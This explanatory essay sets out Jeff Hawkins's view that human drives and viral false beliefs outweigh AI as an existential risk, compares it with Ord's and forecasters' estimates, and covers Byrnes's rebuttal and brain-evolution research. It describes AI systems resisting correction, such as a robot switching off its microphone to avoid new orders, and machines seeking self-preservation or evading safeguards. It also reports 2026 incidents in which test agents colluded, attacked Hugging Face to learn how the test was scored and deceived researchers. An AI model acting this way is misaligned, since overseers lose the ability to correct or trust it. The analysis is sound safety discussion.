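# Jeff Hawkins on human-made existential risk: the "old brain" and false beliefs

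## Hawkins's case that human brains are the greater danger

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a loss after which humanity never regains its long-term potential. Asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes qualify, but researchers in the field worry more about dangers that people create: nuclear war, engineered diseases, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence. Jeff Hawkins, an American computer entrepreneur who became a brain researcher, took up the subject in 2021 and argued, unusually, that human brains pose an existential threat and intelligent machines do not.

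Hawkins founded the handheld-computer companies Palm and Handspring and, according to a brain researcher's review in The Humanist, spent his Palm fortune on trying to understand the brain. His company Numenta works on brain theory and on machines that would use the same principles. The first part of his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021) covers his theory of the brain, the second covers machine intelligence, and the third covers the future of humanity. His case against the human brain is in chapters 12 and 13, "False Beliefs" and "The Existential Risks of Human Intelligence".

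Those chapters make little use of the detailed theory in part one, as the reviewer for The Humanist noticed. The argument depends on a division of the brain into two parts and an account of how people come to represent the world, so a reader can follow it while doubting everything Hawkins believes about the brain's fine circuitry.

### The old brain and the neocortex

In *Jeff Hawkins*, a podcast interview with Guy Kawasaki about Hawkins's new book, Hawkins divides the brain into two parts. The neocortex is the wrinkled outer sheet, about the size of a dinner napkin and two and a half millimetres thick. Only mammals have one, and in humans it fills about 70 percent of the brain's volume. Hawkins regards it as the organ of intelligence, which people use to see, hear, speak and think. He calls everything else, from the spinal cord and brain stem up, the "old brain", because some of those structures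 evolved much earlier. He says these structures control breathing, heart rate, eating, sex, emotion and basic behaviour.

According to Hawkins, the neocortex does not directly control any muscle. It sends signals to older parts of the brain, which move the body. A swimmer can use her neocortex to decide to hold her breath, but once she runs short of oxygen, the older circuits restart her breathing whatever she has decided.

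Hawkins gives the everyday example of a person on a diet who wants a slice of cake. The knowledge that eating it is a bad idea sits in the neocortex, while the appetite comes from the old brain. "The old brain usually wins. We eat the cake", he writes in a passage that a reader posted to Goodreads' *A Thousand Brains Quotes*. He means that people can know the better course and still act on the drive, and he thinks this also holds for governments and nuclear arsenals.

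In Hawkins's theory, the neocortex contains a world model, a learned representation of what exists, where it is and how it behaves. He compares it to an architect's model of a house, which lets the architect see how the house will look from the garden, or work out how far the garage will be from the pool, before construction starts. People use their world model in the same way, to foresee what will happen and to plan. He told Kawasaki that the model resembles a map, which one person can use to trade and another to wage war. The model has no purposes of its own, so these must come from elsewhere, and he thinks that in humans many of them come from the old brain.

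### Old drives, new reach

Hawkins takes his view of those purposes from evolutionary biology, particularly Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Natural selection favours whatever helps genes to copy themselves. Hawkins told Kawasaki that rape and even genocide can benefit the genes of those who commit them, and that nurturing and friendliness can too. So his "old brain" includes good impulses as well as bad ones. When a later interviewer asked him about love, he also attributed it to the old brain. The old-brain drives he fears are the pursuit of status and dominance, hostility to outsiders, and the preference for a gain now even when it leads to a larger loss later.

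Hawkins argues in chapter 13 that for most of human history such drives could not endanger the species, because their effects were local. A warlord could destroy the next valley, or farmers could exhaust their soil and starve, but people elsewhere carried on, usually without hearing of it.

Then people applied their neocortices to physics, chemistry and biology, and acquired technologies that can alter the whole Earth, but their motives did not change. Hawkins writes that human behaviour controls these technologies, and that the "selfish and shortsighted old brain" often dominates human behaviour. He gave Kawasaki three examples. Climate change happened because people became so successful at reproducing and extracting energy. Nuclear weapons remain "a very real threat". And with CRISPR, a tool that makes gene editing easy, someone could design a dangerous virus and release it.

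Hawkins argues that a human failing leads people to create or release the warming, warhead or virus that would do the actual damage. Climate change shows this failing in its mildest form, because people can cause it without malice, by taking a benefit today and leaving the harm to later decades. His account of weapons is harsher. In another passage on Goodreads, he describes autocrats motivated by "wealth, sex, and alpha-male-type dominance", and supporters whose populism draws on racism and xenophobia, which he also counts as old-brain traits.

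Chapter 13 has human *intelligence* in its title, and Hawkins told Kawasaki that "the true threat to our long-term survival is our own intelligence". Yet he places intelligence in the neocortex and traces the trouble to the old brain. These statements are consistent if the threat requires both intelligence and the old brain's drives. Apes with human drives but without human intelligence could never build a warhead, which is hard to dispute. Hawkins also supposes that beings with human intelligence but none of the drives would have no motive to launch one. This is a conjecture, since nobody has met such a being, and his confidence about intelligent machines also depends on it.

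He also grants that only intelligence can get people out of the difficulty. Somebody who understands the climate, for instance, can act on that knowledge. That hope depends on people having roughly accurate beliefs, which he discusses in chapter 12.

### How a world model goes wrong

In Hawkins's theory, a person's world model usually repairs itself. He explained the process to Lex Fridman in *Jeff Hawkins* (August 2021), another podcast interview, using the water bottle on the table. Anyone who reaches for a bottle has mostly unconscious expectations about how heavy and cool it will be and which way the cap turns. If the bottle is hot, or the cap turns the other way, the person is surprised, looks again and revises the model within a second or two. Hawkins described prediction as "how the model corrects itself".

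Hawkins defines a false belief as a part of the brain's model that represents something that does not exist in the physical world. This is broader than the ordinary meaning because it includes things the person would never assert. In one of his examples, the phantom limb, someone who has lost an arm may still feel it because the brain's model still includes it, even though the person knows the arm is gone.

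Language opened a much larger gap by letting people learn about places they had never visited, events from before their birth, and things too small or too slow for anyone to see. People learn nearly all of science and history this way, so the gain was enormous. But they cannot check a historical claim with their own senses. People's models of the objects and faces around them are pretty good, Hawkins said to Fridman, because they test those models all the time. Of what they know only from other people, he asked, "how am I going to know it's right or wrong?" His answer is the scientific method, which he describes as a deliberate search for contrary evidence by people who know they are prone to error.

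Hawkins's example of someone who escapes that search is a believer in a flat Earth. The Earth looks flat from a beach, so direct experience doesn't contradict the belief. The contrary evidence comes second-hand, and the believer distrusts anything they cannot sense for themselves. They can dismiss photographs as fakes, explorers as liars, and the Moon landings as a Hollywood production. Hawkins says that anyone who applies this rule consistently and is not an astronaut will end up believing the Earth is flat. Living among people who agree also helps sustain the belief. Believers once had to move to an isolated community for that, but now they can surround themselves with agreement by choosing which videos to watch.

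In this account, a healthy brain can form a false belief. The flat-Earther's model fits the evidence he accepts, and it is wrong because he accepts so little. The Humanist's reviewer complained that Hawkins writes about learning as if each person did it alone, and says nothing about how relationships shape and distort what people perceive. That objection is reasonable against the theory of learning in part one. It is weaker against chapter 12, where false beliefs come mostly from hearsay and like-minded company, although even there Hawkins describes the process from one person's perspective.

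### Beliefs that spread

Hawkins worries about false beliefs that persist and spread, since a lone flat-Earther endangers no one. He finds that these beliefs share three features: people cannot check them by direct experience, believers have a way of dismissing contrary evidence, and the beliefs give them a reason to spread them to others.

He applies these to the belief that climate change is not a threat. People cannot observe climate change directly. They see weather, which has always varied and included storms and heatwaves, while the trend shows up only in measurements from many places over many years. They therefore depend on scientists for the evidence, and deniers need reasons to discount what scientists say, such as that researchers exaggerate to win grants or that their studies are flawed. Some people and businesses readily accept these reasons because climate policy would cost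 them money in the near term. Their short-sighted interest gives them a motive to ignore the evidence, which links the two halves of Hawkins's case. The belief spreads because it comes with the moral claim that climate policy is really a scheme to take away people's freedom, and that anyone who values freedom therefore has a duty to warn others.

Hawkins calls a belief viral if it leads its holders to act in ways that spread it. Such a belief can be true, as "The well is contaminated, tell everyone" might be, and may even save a village. But Hawkins argues that whether a belief is viral has little to do with whether it is true, and he illustrates this with an invented history book that orders its readers to spread its account of the past. Readers who obey create more readers, some of whom also obey, and nobody has to check the history. A rival book with better facts but no such order could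 easily end up with fewer readers.

Dawkins, who wrote the foreword to *A Thousand Brains*, coined the word "meme" for ideas that people copy from one another in this way. Hawkins adds that viral beliefs and the genes of the people who hold them can help each other replicate. Suppose some people believe that couples should have many children and raise them as believers. The children inherit their parents' genes and learn their parents' belief, so both become more common, whether or not the belief is true. "Life is about replication", Hawkins writes, and a correct model of the world only sometimes helps with replication.

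This claim is bleaker than the one about flat-Earthers. If it is right, better information will not correct every false belief, because some persist for the same reason a successful gene does.

### Which false beliefs threaten everyone

Many viral false beliefs do harm without endangering humanity. Hawkins's example is the belief that vaccines cause autism, which has all three ingredients. Parents cannot observe whether a vaccine caused their child's autism, because finding out takes a study of a great many children. Believers can dismiss the studies by supposing that doctors are ignorant or hiding something. And people who think they are saving children from harm will naturally tell other parents. Children can die as a result. But Hawkins judges beliefs by the scale of their worst outcome, and he does not call this one an existential threat because those deaths would not bring down civilisation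 or make the Earth unliveable.

Hawkins considers two beliefs dangerous enough to threaten human survival. One is that climate change is harmless. People who believe this will not act, and he thinks that unchecked warming could eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. The other is that an afterlife matters more than this life. Hawkins accepts that belief in an afterlife can be benign on its own, but someone who puts the next life first may accept mass destruction in this one, or even seek it, if he thinks it will bring him and his fellow believers to the right place. Such a person could once have burned a city, and with nuclear weapons he could now start a war that nobody survives.

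Climate denial causes harm through inaction, which requires enough believers to block policy for decades. With the afterlife belief, a handful of people could cause the harm in a single act if they had the weapons.

Hawkins's confidence that there is no afterlife has less support than his confidence about the climate. He told Kawasaki a story, which also appears in the book, about a school playground in Greenlawn, New York, where other children were comparing religions when he was seven or eight. He noticed that the religions could not all be right, and concluded that almost certainly they were all wrong. That conclusion does not follow, because one of several incompatible religions could still be correct. No observation counts against an afterlife the way a photograph from orbit counts against a flat Earth. But little in his argument about danger depends on this, because a commander who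 would trade the Earth for paradise threatens everyone living on it whether or not paradise exists.

### The ranking

In "Final Thoughts", the book's closing pages, Hawkins writes that the danger from old-brain drives and false beliefs, combined with technologies that can affect the whole planet, is "far greater than the presumed threat of AI". He gives no probability or date for either danger. In conversation he has been loose about the timescale, saying that a collapse of civilisation might be a thousand years away.

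Hawkins held to the ranking in August 2021, five months after publication. When Fridman asked which aspect of human nature worried him most for the survival of the species, he again named how hard people find it to separate their reason from their evolutionary heritage and how prone they are to false beliefs. Fridman suggested that humanity was getting better at overcoming its inheritance. Hawkins agreed but said he still worried, because terrorists could get hold of nuclear bombs tomorrow. The position described here dates from 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. At the time, he was telling interviewers that no existing machine worked on the principles that real intelligence requires.

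Hawkins takes seriously the danger that people will turn intelligent machines on each other. He told Kawasaki that a computer in a guided missile is dangerous, and that people could put intelligent machines to bad uses as well. But he rejects the idea that the machines will turn on people of their own accord, since he sees no reason why a machine without old-brain drives should want to. He counts misuse as a human danger, along with warheads and engineered viruses, and this accounts for part of the gap he sees between the danger from humans and the danger from AI. Anyone who counts AI-assisted attacks as an AI danger will find the gap narrower, even if they agree with him about everything else.

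## How his ranking compares with existential-risk research

Hawkins puts no numbers on the dangers he ranks, but existential-risk researchers often do. The best-known estimates are in *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He put the risk from unaligned AI, meaning AI with aims that conflict with people's, at 1 in 10, the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and the risks from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. These are one person's judgements, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the book, quotes his warning that the numbers are meant to show only "the right order of magnitude".

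### Estimates by hazard

Ord and Hawkins agree that people now endanger themselves more than nature does. Ord explained why in a podcast interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1 percent chance of extinction per century, the species would have had roughly one chance in 500 million of lasting this long. So the natural risk must be much lower, and Ord puts it at around 1 in 10,000 per century. Nuclear weapons and gene editing are less than a century old, so there is no comparable record of surviving them.

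Hawkins and Ord also both fear engineered viruses. Hawkins told Fridman that a lot of people could make a virus capable of wiping out humanity, and that such a virus needs "no intelligence", only self-replication. Ord rates engineered pandemics about 300 times as dangerous as natural ones. Natural pathogens evolve to spread, and killing their hosts helps them only incidentally, but a weapons programme or a murderous cult may try to kill as many people as possible.

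They disagree about AI. Larger groups have also estimated existential risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on long-run risks. According to its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants included 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The institute published the forecasts in 2023. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent.

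A reader's comment beneath the announcement breaks down the superforecasters' extinction figures by hazard. Ord's figures also cover disasters that leave survivors but permanently ruin humanity's prospects, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

| Hazard | Ord, existential catastrophe within 100 years | Median superforecaster, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% |
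| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| All hazards | about 17% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought extinction from AI was far less likely than Ord did, but they still rated it five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. They also rated engineered pathogens a lower risk than nuclear war, so they disagreed with Ord and Hawkins about viruses.

There are reasons to distrust all these numbers. About 42 percent of the experts, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk unusually seriously. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, although participants had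 incentives to share their best arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked 38 of the shorter-range forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did equally well overall, and that both underestimated AI progress. These results weaken any low estimate of extinction risk that relied on AI arriving slowly, but they don't show which group is right about extinction, because a technology can advance quickly and remain safe.

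AI is also the largest risk in more recent estimates. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the mean estimate in March 2026 was a 5 percent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100. AI accounted for about 3 of those 5 percentage points. Ord's total is more than three times as high, but AI makes up the same share, about 60 percent.

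AI researchers disagree about the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high estimates. People attending a Harvard event on the subject gave an average estimate of 50.5 percent beforehand, which suggests that such events attract people who are already worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and it cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun as putting the risk at effectively zero. Hawkins's view is close to LeCun's and is a minority position, though a survey of opinion cannot show that it is wrong.

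### Climate change and the example of Mars

Hawkins argues that unchecked warming could make the Earth uninhabitable, and he supports this by remarking that Mars was once more like Earth. Mars did once have thicker air and liquid surface water, so a planet can lose conditions suitable for life. But Mars went cold, and much of its atmosphere escaped into space. It has about a tenth of the Earth's mass and lost its global magnetic field some four billion years ago. Burning coal and oil does not cause this kind of atmospheric loss on Earth.

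Venus would be a better comparison. On a planet with a runaway greenhouse effect, the oceans evaporate, the water vapour traps more heat, and the temperature rises by hundreds of degrees. While writing his book, Ord hoped to rule this out for the Earth. He told Wiblin and colleagues about a paper in *Nature* which found that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause it unless the Sun brightened or the Earth moved closer, but he was reluctant to treat one paper as conclusive. He also mentioned a "moist greenhouse" effect that might add around 40°C. He thought this improbable, but it is possible in some models.

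Lesser warming could still be terrible. The leading models Ord drew on projected that burning all the fossil fuel people are confident they can reach would warm the Earth by 9 to 13°C by 2300. But about four years after the book, Ord judged in *The Precipice Revisited* that the existential risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were no longer following the worst of the standard scenarios. The UN's climate panel had also narrowed its likely range for the warming that doubling carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes the most extreme outcomes less likely.

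Hawkins and Ord disagree partly because they define "existential" differently. Hawkins includes a lasting collapse of civilisation, while Ord includes a collapse only if humanity never recovers. But their disagreement about Earth becoming uninhabitable is factual, and the evidence favours Ord.

### Causes and hazards

The two rankings also sort different things. Ord mostly lists the hazards that would do the damage, while Hawkins lists the human failings that would lead someone to set them off. Suppose a company skips safety tests to beat a rival, and its AI then escapes control and kills everyone. Ord would count that under unaligned AI, while Hawkins could count it under either short-sightedness or the drive for dominance.

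The example is plausible, since Ord's update describes a race between AI laboratories that became, in 2023, a race between some of the largest companies on Earth. He worries that racing leads developers to cut corners on safety. Hawkins's claim that old-brain drives and false beliefs are "far greater" than the threat of AI therefore compares a cause with one of its possible effects, and both could be large.

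Ord is closer to Hawkins on the underlying cause than the table suggests. Following the astronomer Carl Sagan, he says humanity is "growing powerful without growing commensurately wise". He also measures how much a cause contributes to the danger. He calls anything that raises the total existential risk a *risk factor*, whether or not it could destroy humanity by itself, and measures it by how far the total for the coming century would fall without it. Ord guessed to Wiblin and colleagues that removing any chance of war between great powers would cut the total by about a tenth. A tenth of his 1 in 6 total is 1 in 60, or more than one and a half percentage points, far more than all the natural hazards put together.

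Hawkins's causes fit this scheme. The belief that climate change is harmless could matter at most as much as climate change itself. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at 0.1 percent as a direct hazard, and between 0.1 and 1 percent as a risk factor that strains governments and international relations. By his estimates, ending climate denial would reduce existential risk by about one percentage point at most. The drive for dominance affects more risks, because it could contribute to nuclear war, biological weapons and careless AI development. A century without it might be much safer, but Ord offers no estimate for that case.

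Ord points out that risk factors overlap, so their contributions need not add up to the total risk. Great-power war and the drive for dominance, for example, would account for much of the same risk. He also warns that people can use the idea of risk factors to justify working on almost anything, because a very large factor may be one that everything affects slightly and nobody can change much. Human nature seems likely to be such a factor.

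Ord reached his 10 percent estimate for AI by multiplying a 50 percent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20 percent chance that humanity would then lose control of its future as a result. Hawkins also expects machines to surpass people, but he would put the second figure at or near zero. Without the AI risk, Ord's total would fall to about 1 in 15 if his other estimates stayed the same, and nearly all of that would come from human beings and their other technologies. Hawkins's ranking would then be right, so its accuracy depends mainly on whether a machine with no old brain can be dangerous by itself.

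### Hawkins's argument that machines are benign

Hawkins separates three things that he thinks people confuse when they imagine a hostile AI: replication, motivation and intelligence. He fears replication in machines as much as in viruses. He told Fridman that nobody should ever build a self-replicating machine, though he did not expect one within a hundred years, because a factory that builds factories would have to mine its materials, find its energy and run its whole supply chain without people. (AI software could replicate more easily, since it needs only another suitable computer, and Hawkins's warning also covered the virtual world.) He thinks motivation can be dangerous too, but that a machine has only the motivations its designers give it. He said intelligence is "not risky at all."

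Here he relies on his comparison of the world model to a map, which has no purposes of its own. Engineers would have to put an artificial neocortex inside something that acts, such as a car, and give it goals and safeguards. His own car follows his controls until it detects an obstacle, then brakes regardless of them. So he accepts that machines will sometimes override human commands, but only where somebody has programmed them to.

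In Chapter 11 of *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins applies this to misaligned goals. He calls the worry a "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which someone gives a machine a task and it treats any attempt to stop it as an obstacle. He argues that this would require two improbable things. First, the machine would have to accept its first request and then ignore later ones, and he asks why anyone would design it that way. Second, it would have to control enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it. He thinks people can prevent this by never giving one system that much control, just as no single person can launch a nuclear missile.

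The writer Sam Harris challenged Hawkins on this in *The Future of Intelligence*, a July 2021 episode of his *Making Sense* podcast. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a listener's account, Harris argued that machines will think so much faster than people that even their makers will not follow what happens inside them. He argued that with so much complexity, there must be countless ways to stumble into grave danger. Hawkins conceded that there was risk, but not existential risk. He replied that people who feared for the species "don't understand what intelligence is" and were projecting onto machines the way humans have treated animals and each other. Engineers could put bad things into computers, just as they could make bad cars, he said, but "we don't do that".

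The listener was unconvinced by that last remark, with reason, because people have made bad cars, sometimes knowingly, and Harris was asking about harm that nobody intends. Hawkins gave Fridman his own version a month later. He said Harris had used the word "intuition", which Hawkins saw as the heart of the problem, because he himself was describing something he understood and was building. Understanding a mechanism gives him some authority, but it isn't enough to predict what the mechanism will do once somebody connects it to goals and puts it to use in the world. Fridman made this objection using Twitter's recommendation system, whose workings engineers understood long before anyone understood its effects on society.

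### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says Hawkins first got him interested in brain-like AI, and he accepts most of Hawkins's account of the neocortex. He also agrees that intelligence and motivation are separate. Hawkins therefore cannot say that Byrnes misunderstands intelligence, yet Byrnes argued in a 2021 review of the book that AI is dangerous anyway.

Hawkins acknowledges that a useful machine needs motivations. He writes of sending robots to build a settlement on Mars, and they would need to be motivated to do the work. In his account of human motivation, the neocortex recognizes without emotion that one route to food crosses a field where tigers live, and the old brain, which associates tigers with danger, rejects the plan. Byrnes calls the part that accepts or rejects plans the Judge, and asks what engineers should put in it.

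Byrnes supposes that the Judge is a fairly simple program, because a second intelligent machine would need motivations of its own, which would raise the same problem again. To build a settlement, the robots must make oxygen, which requires a machine with a gear that needs a lubricant. The Judge has no concept of a lubricant, so it has to learn that certain patterns of activity in the artificial neocortex tend to lead to things it already approves of, and to approve of those patterns too.

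Byrnes sees two ways this can fail. Engineers may give the Judge a rule that doesn't capture what they want. He imagines a machine running a company under the rule that a higher share price is good. It makes sensible business decisions for a year or two, then hacks the stock exchange and sets the price to infinity. Or the rule may be fine, but the approvals the system has learned may drift from how the rule would rate the actual results.

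Byrnes uses Hawkins himself as an example of the second failure. Evolution gave Hawkins an old brain to steer his neocortex, but his book recommends that the neocortex thwart the old brain and discusses how it can. A motivational system has thus produced an intelligent agent that wants to defeat it. A machine that wanted to defeat the goals its engineer had installed would be misaligned. The example also fits poorly with the comparison to a map, since a map has no desires.

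Byrnes then turns to the first of Hawkins's two conditions, that someone would have to design a machine to ignore later requests. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead. It predicts that if it hears the new order, it will never fetch the coffee. Its Judge still scores plans by whether coffee arrives, so it rejects any plan that includes listening and approves one in which the robot switches off its microphone. The robot has acquired an *instrumental goal*, one it pursues because it helps achieve another, without anyone designing it to disobey. Staying switched on, gathering resources and making copies of itself can all become goals in the same way, which connects motivation and replication, two things that Hawkins treats separately.

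Byrnes agrees that the obvious answer is to choose a better goal, such as fetching coffee unless told otherwise, but says nobody knows how to install a complicated goal precisely. He thinks a safeguard modelled on the car's brakes would help mostly while the machine was still unintelligent. A simple program that blocks the machine from copying its own code will not hold for long against a cleverer machine that tries to get round it.

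A commenter suggested that the Judge could be a trained neural network, complex but with no motives of its own. Byrnes said it might be, and wondered how one would train it. Another commenter asked about leaving out the Judge, which comes closest to the map Hawkins has in mind. Byrnes had once liked that idea, but he had come to doubt that a system without rewards could learn to tackle hard problems, and he expected people to want robots that do things.

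He acknowledges that his argument doesn't show that disaster will happen. Things might turn out fine, he says, but nobody should call the problem solvable before seeing a solution. His argument challenges Hawkins's first condition much more than the second, because an owner can still unplug a robot that disobeys by switching off its microphone.

### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In 2021 both sides were arguing about machines that did not exist. By 2026 companies were running AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and some of these agents broke into outside computers during security tests. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated (August 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*) and found that about 1,200 agents that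 were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Anthropic described four break-ins by its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up gave the models access to the real internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted signs that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide this.

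Anthropic's models were instructed to break into something and broke into the wrong thing, which was a failure of care and involved no new goal. The attack on Hugging Face bears more directly on Hawkins's argument. Nobody asked the agents to find out how the test was scored, but that information is useful to an agent trying to do well on it. This is much the kind of goal that Byrnes described, and it appeared without any old brain. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton drew a similar lesson. Hinton noted that the agents had worked together and deceived the researchers, and argued that an AI could want people out of the way because of subgoals it had worked out for itself, with no malicious person behind it.

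Causing human extinction would take far more. The agents had no control over factories, power stations or weapons, and breaking into a technology company falls far short of defeating every human effort to stop a machine. Hawkins could fairly say that his second condition remains unmet. His confidence in safeguards looks less justified, since Ma reports that some of OpenAI's later incidents happened after the company added protections in response to the first.

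He could also say that he was never talking about these machines. In a later interview, Sima's *'AI will not destroy humanity'*, he said that "Chatbots only know the statistics of text" and again ruled out AI turning on humanity. *AI Isn't Intelligent*, an episode of the video series Life with Machines, presents him as arguing that deep learning, the method behind today's systems, is elaborate pattern matching. But if his assurance covers only machines built on the principles of the neocortex, it doesn't help anyone judge whether to fear the AI that companies are building. He had also already pointed out, using viruses as his example, that something can be extremely dangerous without being intelligent.

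Hawkins's best reply may be that people were at fault throughout. They chose the goals, connected the test machines to the internet, and kept building under commercial pressure. That makes the incidents examples of the human failings he lists, but they are still AI hazards.

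## Whether old drives and viral beliefs explain the dangers

Hawkins thinks old-brain drives and false beliefs make people dangerous. Research on both, most of it done without his argument in mind, supports parts of each explanation and undermines others.

### From MacLean and Koestler to Hawkins

The American neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed in the 1960s that people have a "triune brain" of three parts that evolved one after another. In his account, the oldest part came from reptiles and produced instincts such as aggression and the defence of territory. Early mammals added the limbic system, for emotion and parental care, and the neocortex came last and brought reason. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) quotes MacLean's comparison of the three to "interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence and memory.

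The writer Arthur Koestler used this scheme in a 1967 book to explain why humanity seems prone to destroy itself. He argued that evolution had connected the newer parts of the brain poorly to the older ones, so primitive emotion could overpower reason. He thought nuclear weapons had made this defect potentially fatal. Hawkins divides the brain into two parts rather than MacLean's three and has a far more detailed theory of the neocortex, but his diagnosis is close to Koestler's.

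MacLean's account of evolution is wrong, as the psychologists Joseph Cesario and David Johnson and the biologist Heather Eisthen explained in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020). All vertebrate brains have the same basic regions in different proportions, so evolution did not build the human brain by laying new structures over a reptile's. Steffen and colleagues compare the brain's evolution to that of an elephant's trunk, which is a greatly altered snout rather than a new organ on top of one.

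The neocortex develops from the pallium, a region that fish, frogs and lizards also have. Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues (2026) mapped the pallium of a turtle and a gecko in *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*. Several territories, including the medial and lateral parts of the cortex, had the same organisation in both animals. This suggests that the last common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals, which lived about 320 million years ago, already had them.

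Birds pose another problem for Hawkins. He is right that only mammals have a neocortex, but birds are intelligent without one. Ravens plan ahead, and chickadees remember where they have hidden tens of thousands of seeds. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes experiments in which Fernando García-Moreno's team followed developing neurons in chickens, mice and geckos. The circuits that birds use for complex thought ended up similar to those of the mammalian neocortex, but they formed at different times and in different parts of the embryo, so the two groups probably evolved them independently. *Conscious birds* adds that the sensory areas of the bird brain have layers and columns, which anatomists had looked for there without success.

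The old brain and the neocortex don't do separate jobs, even though they seem to when Hawkins's dieter eats the cake. If they did, his argument about risk could survive the objections above. Steffen and colleagues point out that an emotional response involves the cortex as well as deeper structures, and that thought and emotion overlap in regions such as the cingulate cortex. Cesario and colleagues also object to treating impatience as an animal impulse that reason has failed to control, because taking a reward now can be the better decision when the later one may never come.

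### Byrnes's repair

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who disputes Hawkins's confidence about machines, accepts these criticisms of the anatomy but thinks Hawkins is right in spirit. He divides the brain according to how its parts get their abilities, a scheme that Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls "a remarkable synthesis". In this scheme, more than 90 percent of the brain, including the neocortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, is a learning system that is useless at birth and improves with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a steering system that has innate drives and sends the learning system rewards and other signals. A squirrel's cortex and a person's may learn in similar ways, but the squirrel's steering system rewards it for burying nuts, while the person's rewards gaining status.

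In Byrnes's account, neither system is older than the other. The earliest vertebrates had simple versions of both half a billion years ago, and both have since become more complex.

Much of Hawkins's argument still holds after this change. People have drives that natural selection shaped long before anyone could alter the climate or build a warhead, and those drives still influence what they want. Byrnes cites high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that intelligence doesn't determine motives. They can master science, make elaborate plans and answer questions about ethics correctly without caring about the answers.

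Hawkins's contest between reason and the old brain holds up less well. According to *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, which introduces a revision of Byrnes's work, the steering system is the ultimate source of all human motives, including prosocial ones. A woman who gives up flying for her grandchildren's sake is therefore also acting on inherited drives, perhaps affection or a wish for approval. Hawkins partly accepts this, since he attributes love to the old brain. But then the struggle is among inherited drives, and knowing that a motive comes from the old brain isn't enough to tell whether it is dangerous.

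The same drive can also lead to different kinds of behaviour. The steering system does not represent elections or missiles. It can reward a person for gaining status, but the person has to learn what brings status in their society, so one person might become a warlord and another a chess champion. Human drives have hardly changed since 1945, and in that time governments have come close to nuclear war and also negotiated large cuts in their arsenals. Drives help to explain why the danger exists, but they explain much less about why it rises and falls.

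Hawkins has no special expertise in the old brain's drives. He told Fridman that his team studies only the neocortex, and that other parts of the brain are heavily involved in emotion, greed and people's support for one another. His claims about the drives come from his reading in evolutionary biology and should be judged by the evidence from that field.

### Population growth

Hawkins's main example in chapter 13 is population growth. He says the old brain's desire for children keeps the population growing, which worsens climate change and other problems. This is a good test of his explanation because demographers have measured the results of that desire for decades.

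In the early 1960s, women worldwide had about five children each on average. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the average at 3.3 for 1990 and 2.3 for 2024. More than half of all countries are now below 2.1, the level at which a population with low child mortality replaces itself. The UN expects the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then start to fall. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. n-tv's *Die Zahl der Menschen auf der Erde steigt weiter* (2026) still reported the 10.3 billion figure in July 2026.

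The world's population may peak much sooner. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports on a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think global fertility has probably already dropped below the replacement level. They put that level at about 2.2 children per woman worldwide, because more children die young in poor countries, and they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. Recent births in 37 countries were 9.3 percent below the UN's projections.

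| | United Nations (2024) | Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility falls below replacement | In roughly two decades | Probably by 2026 |
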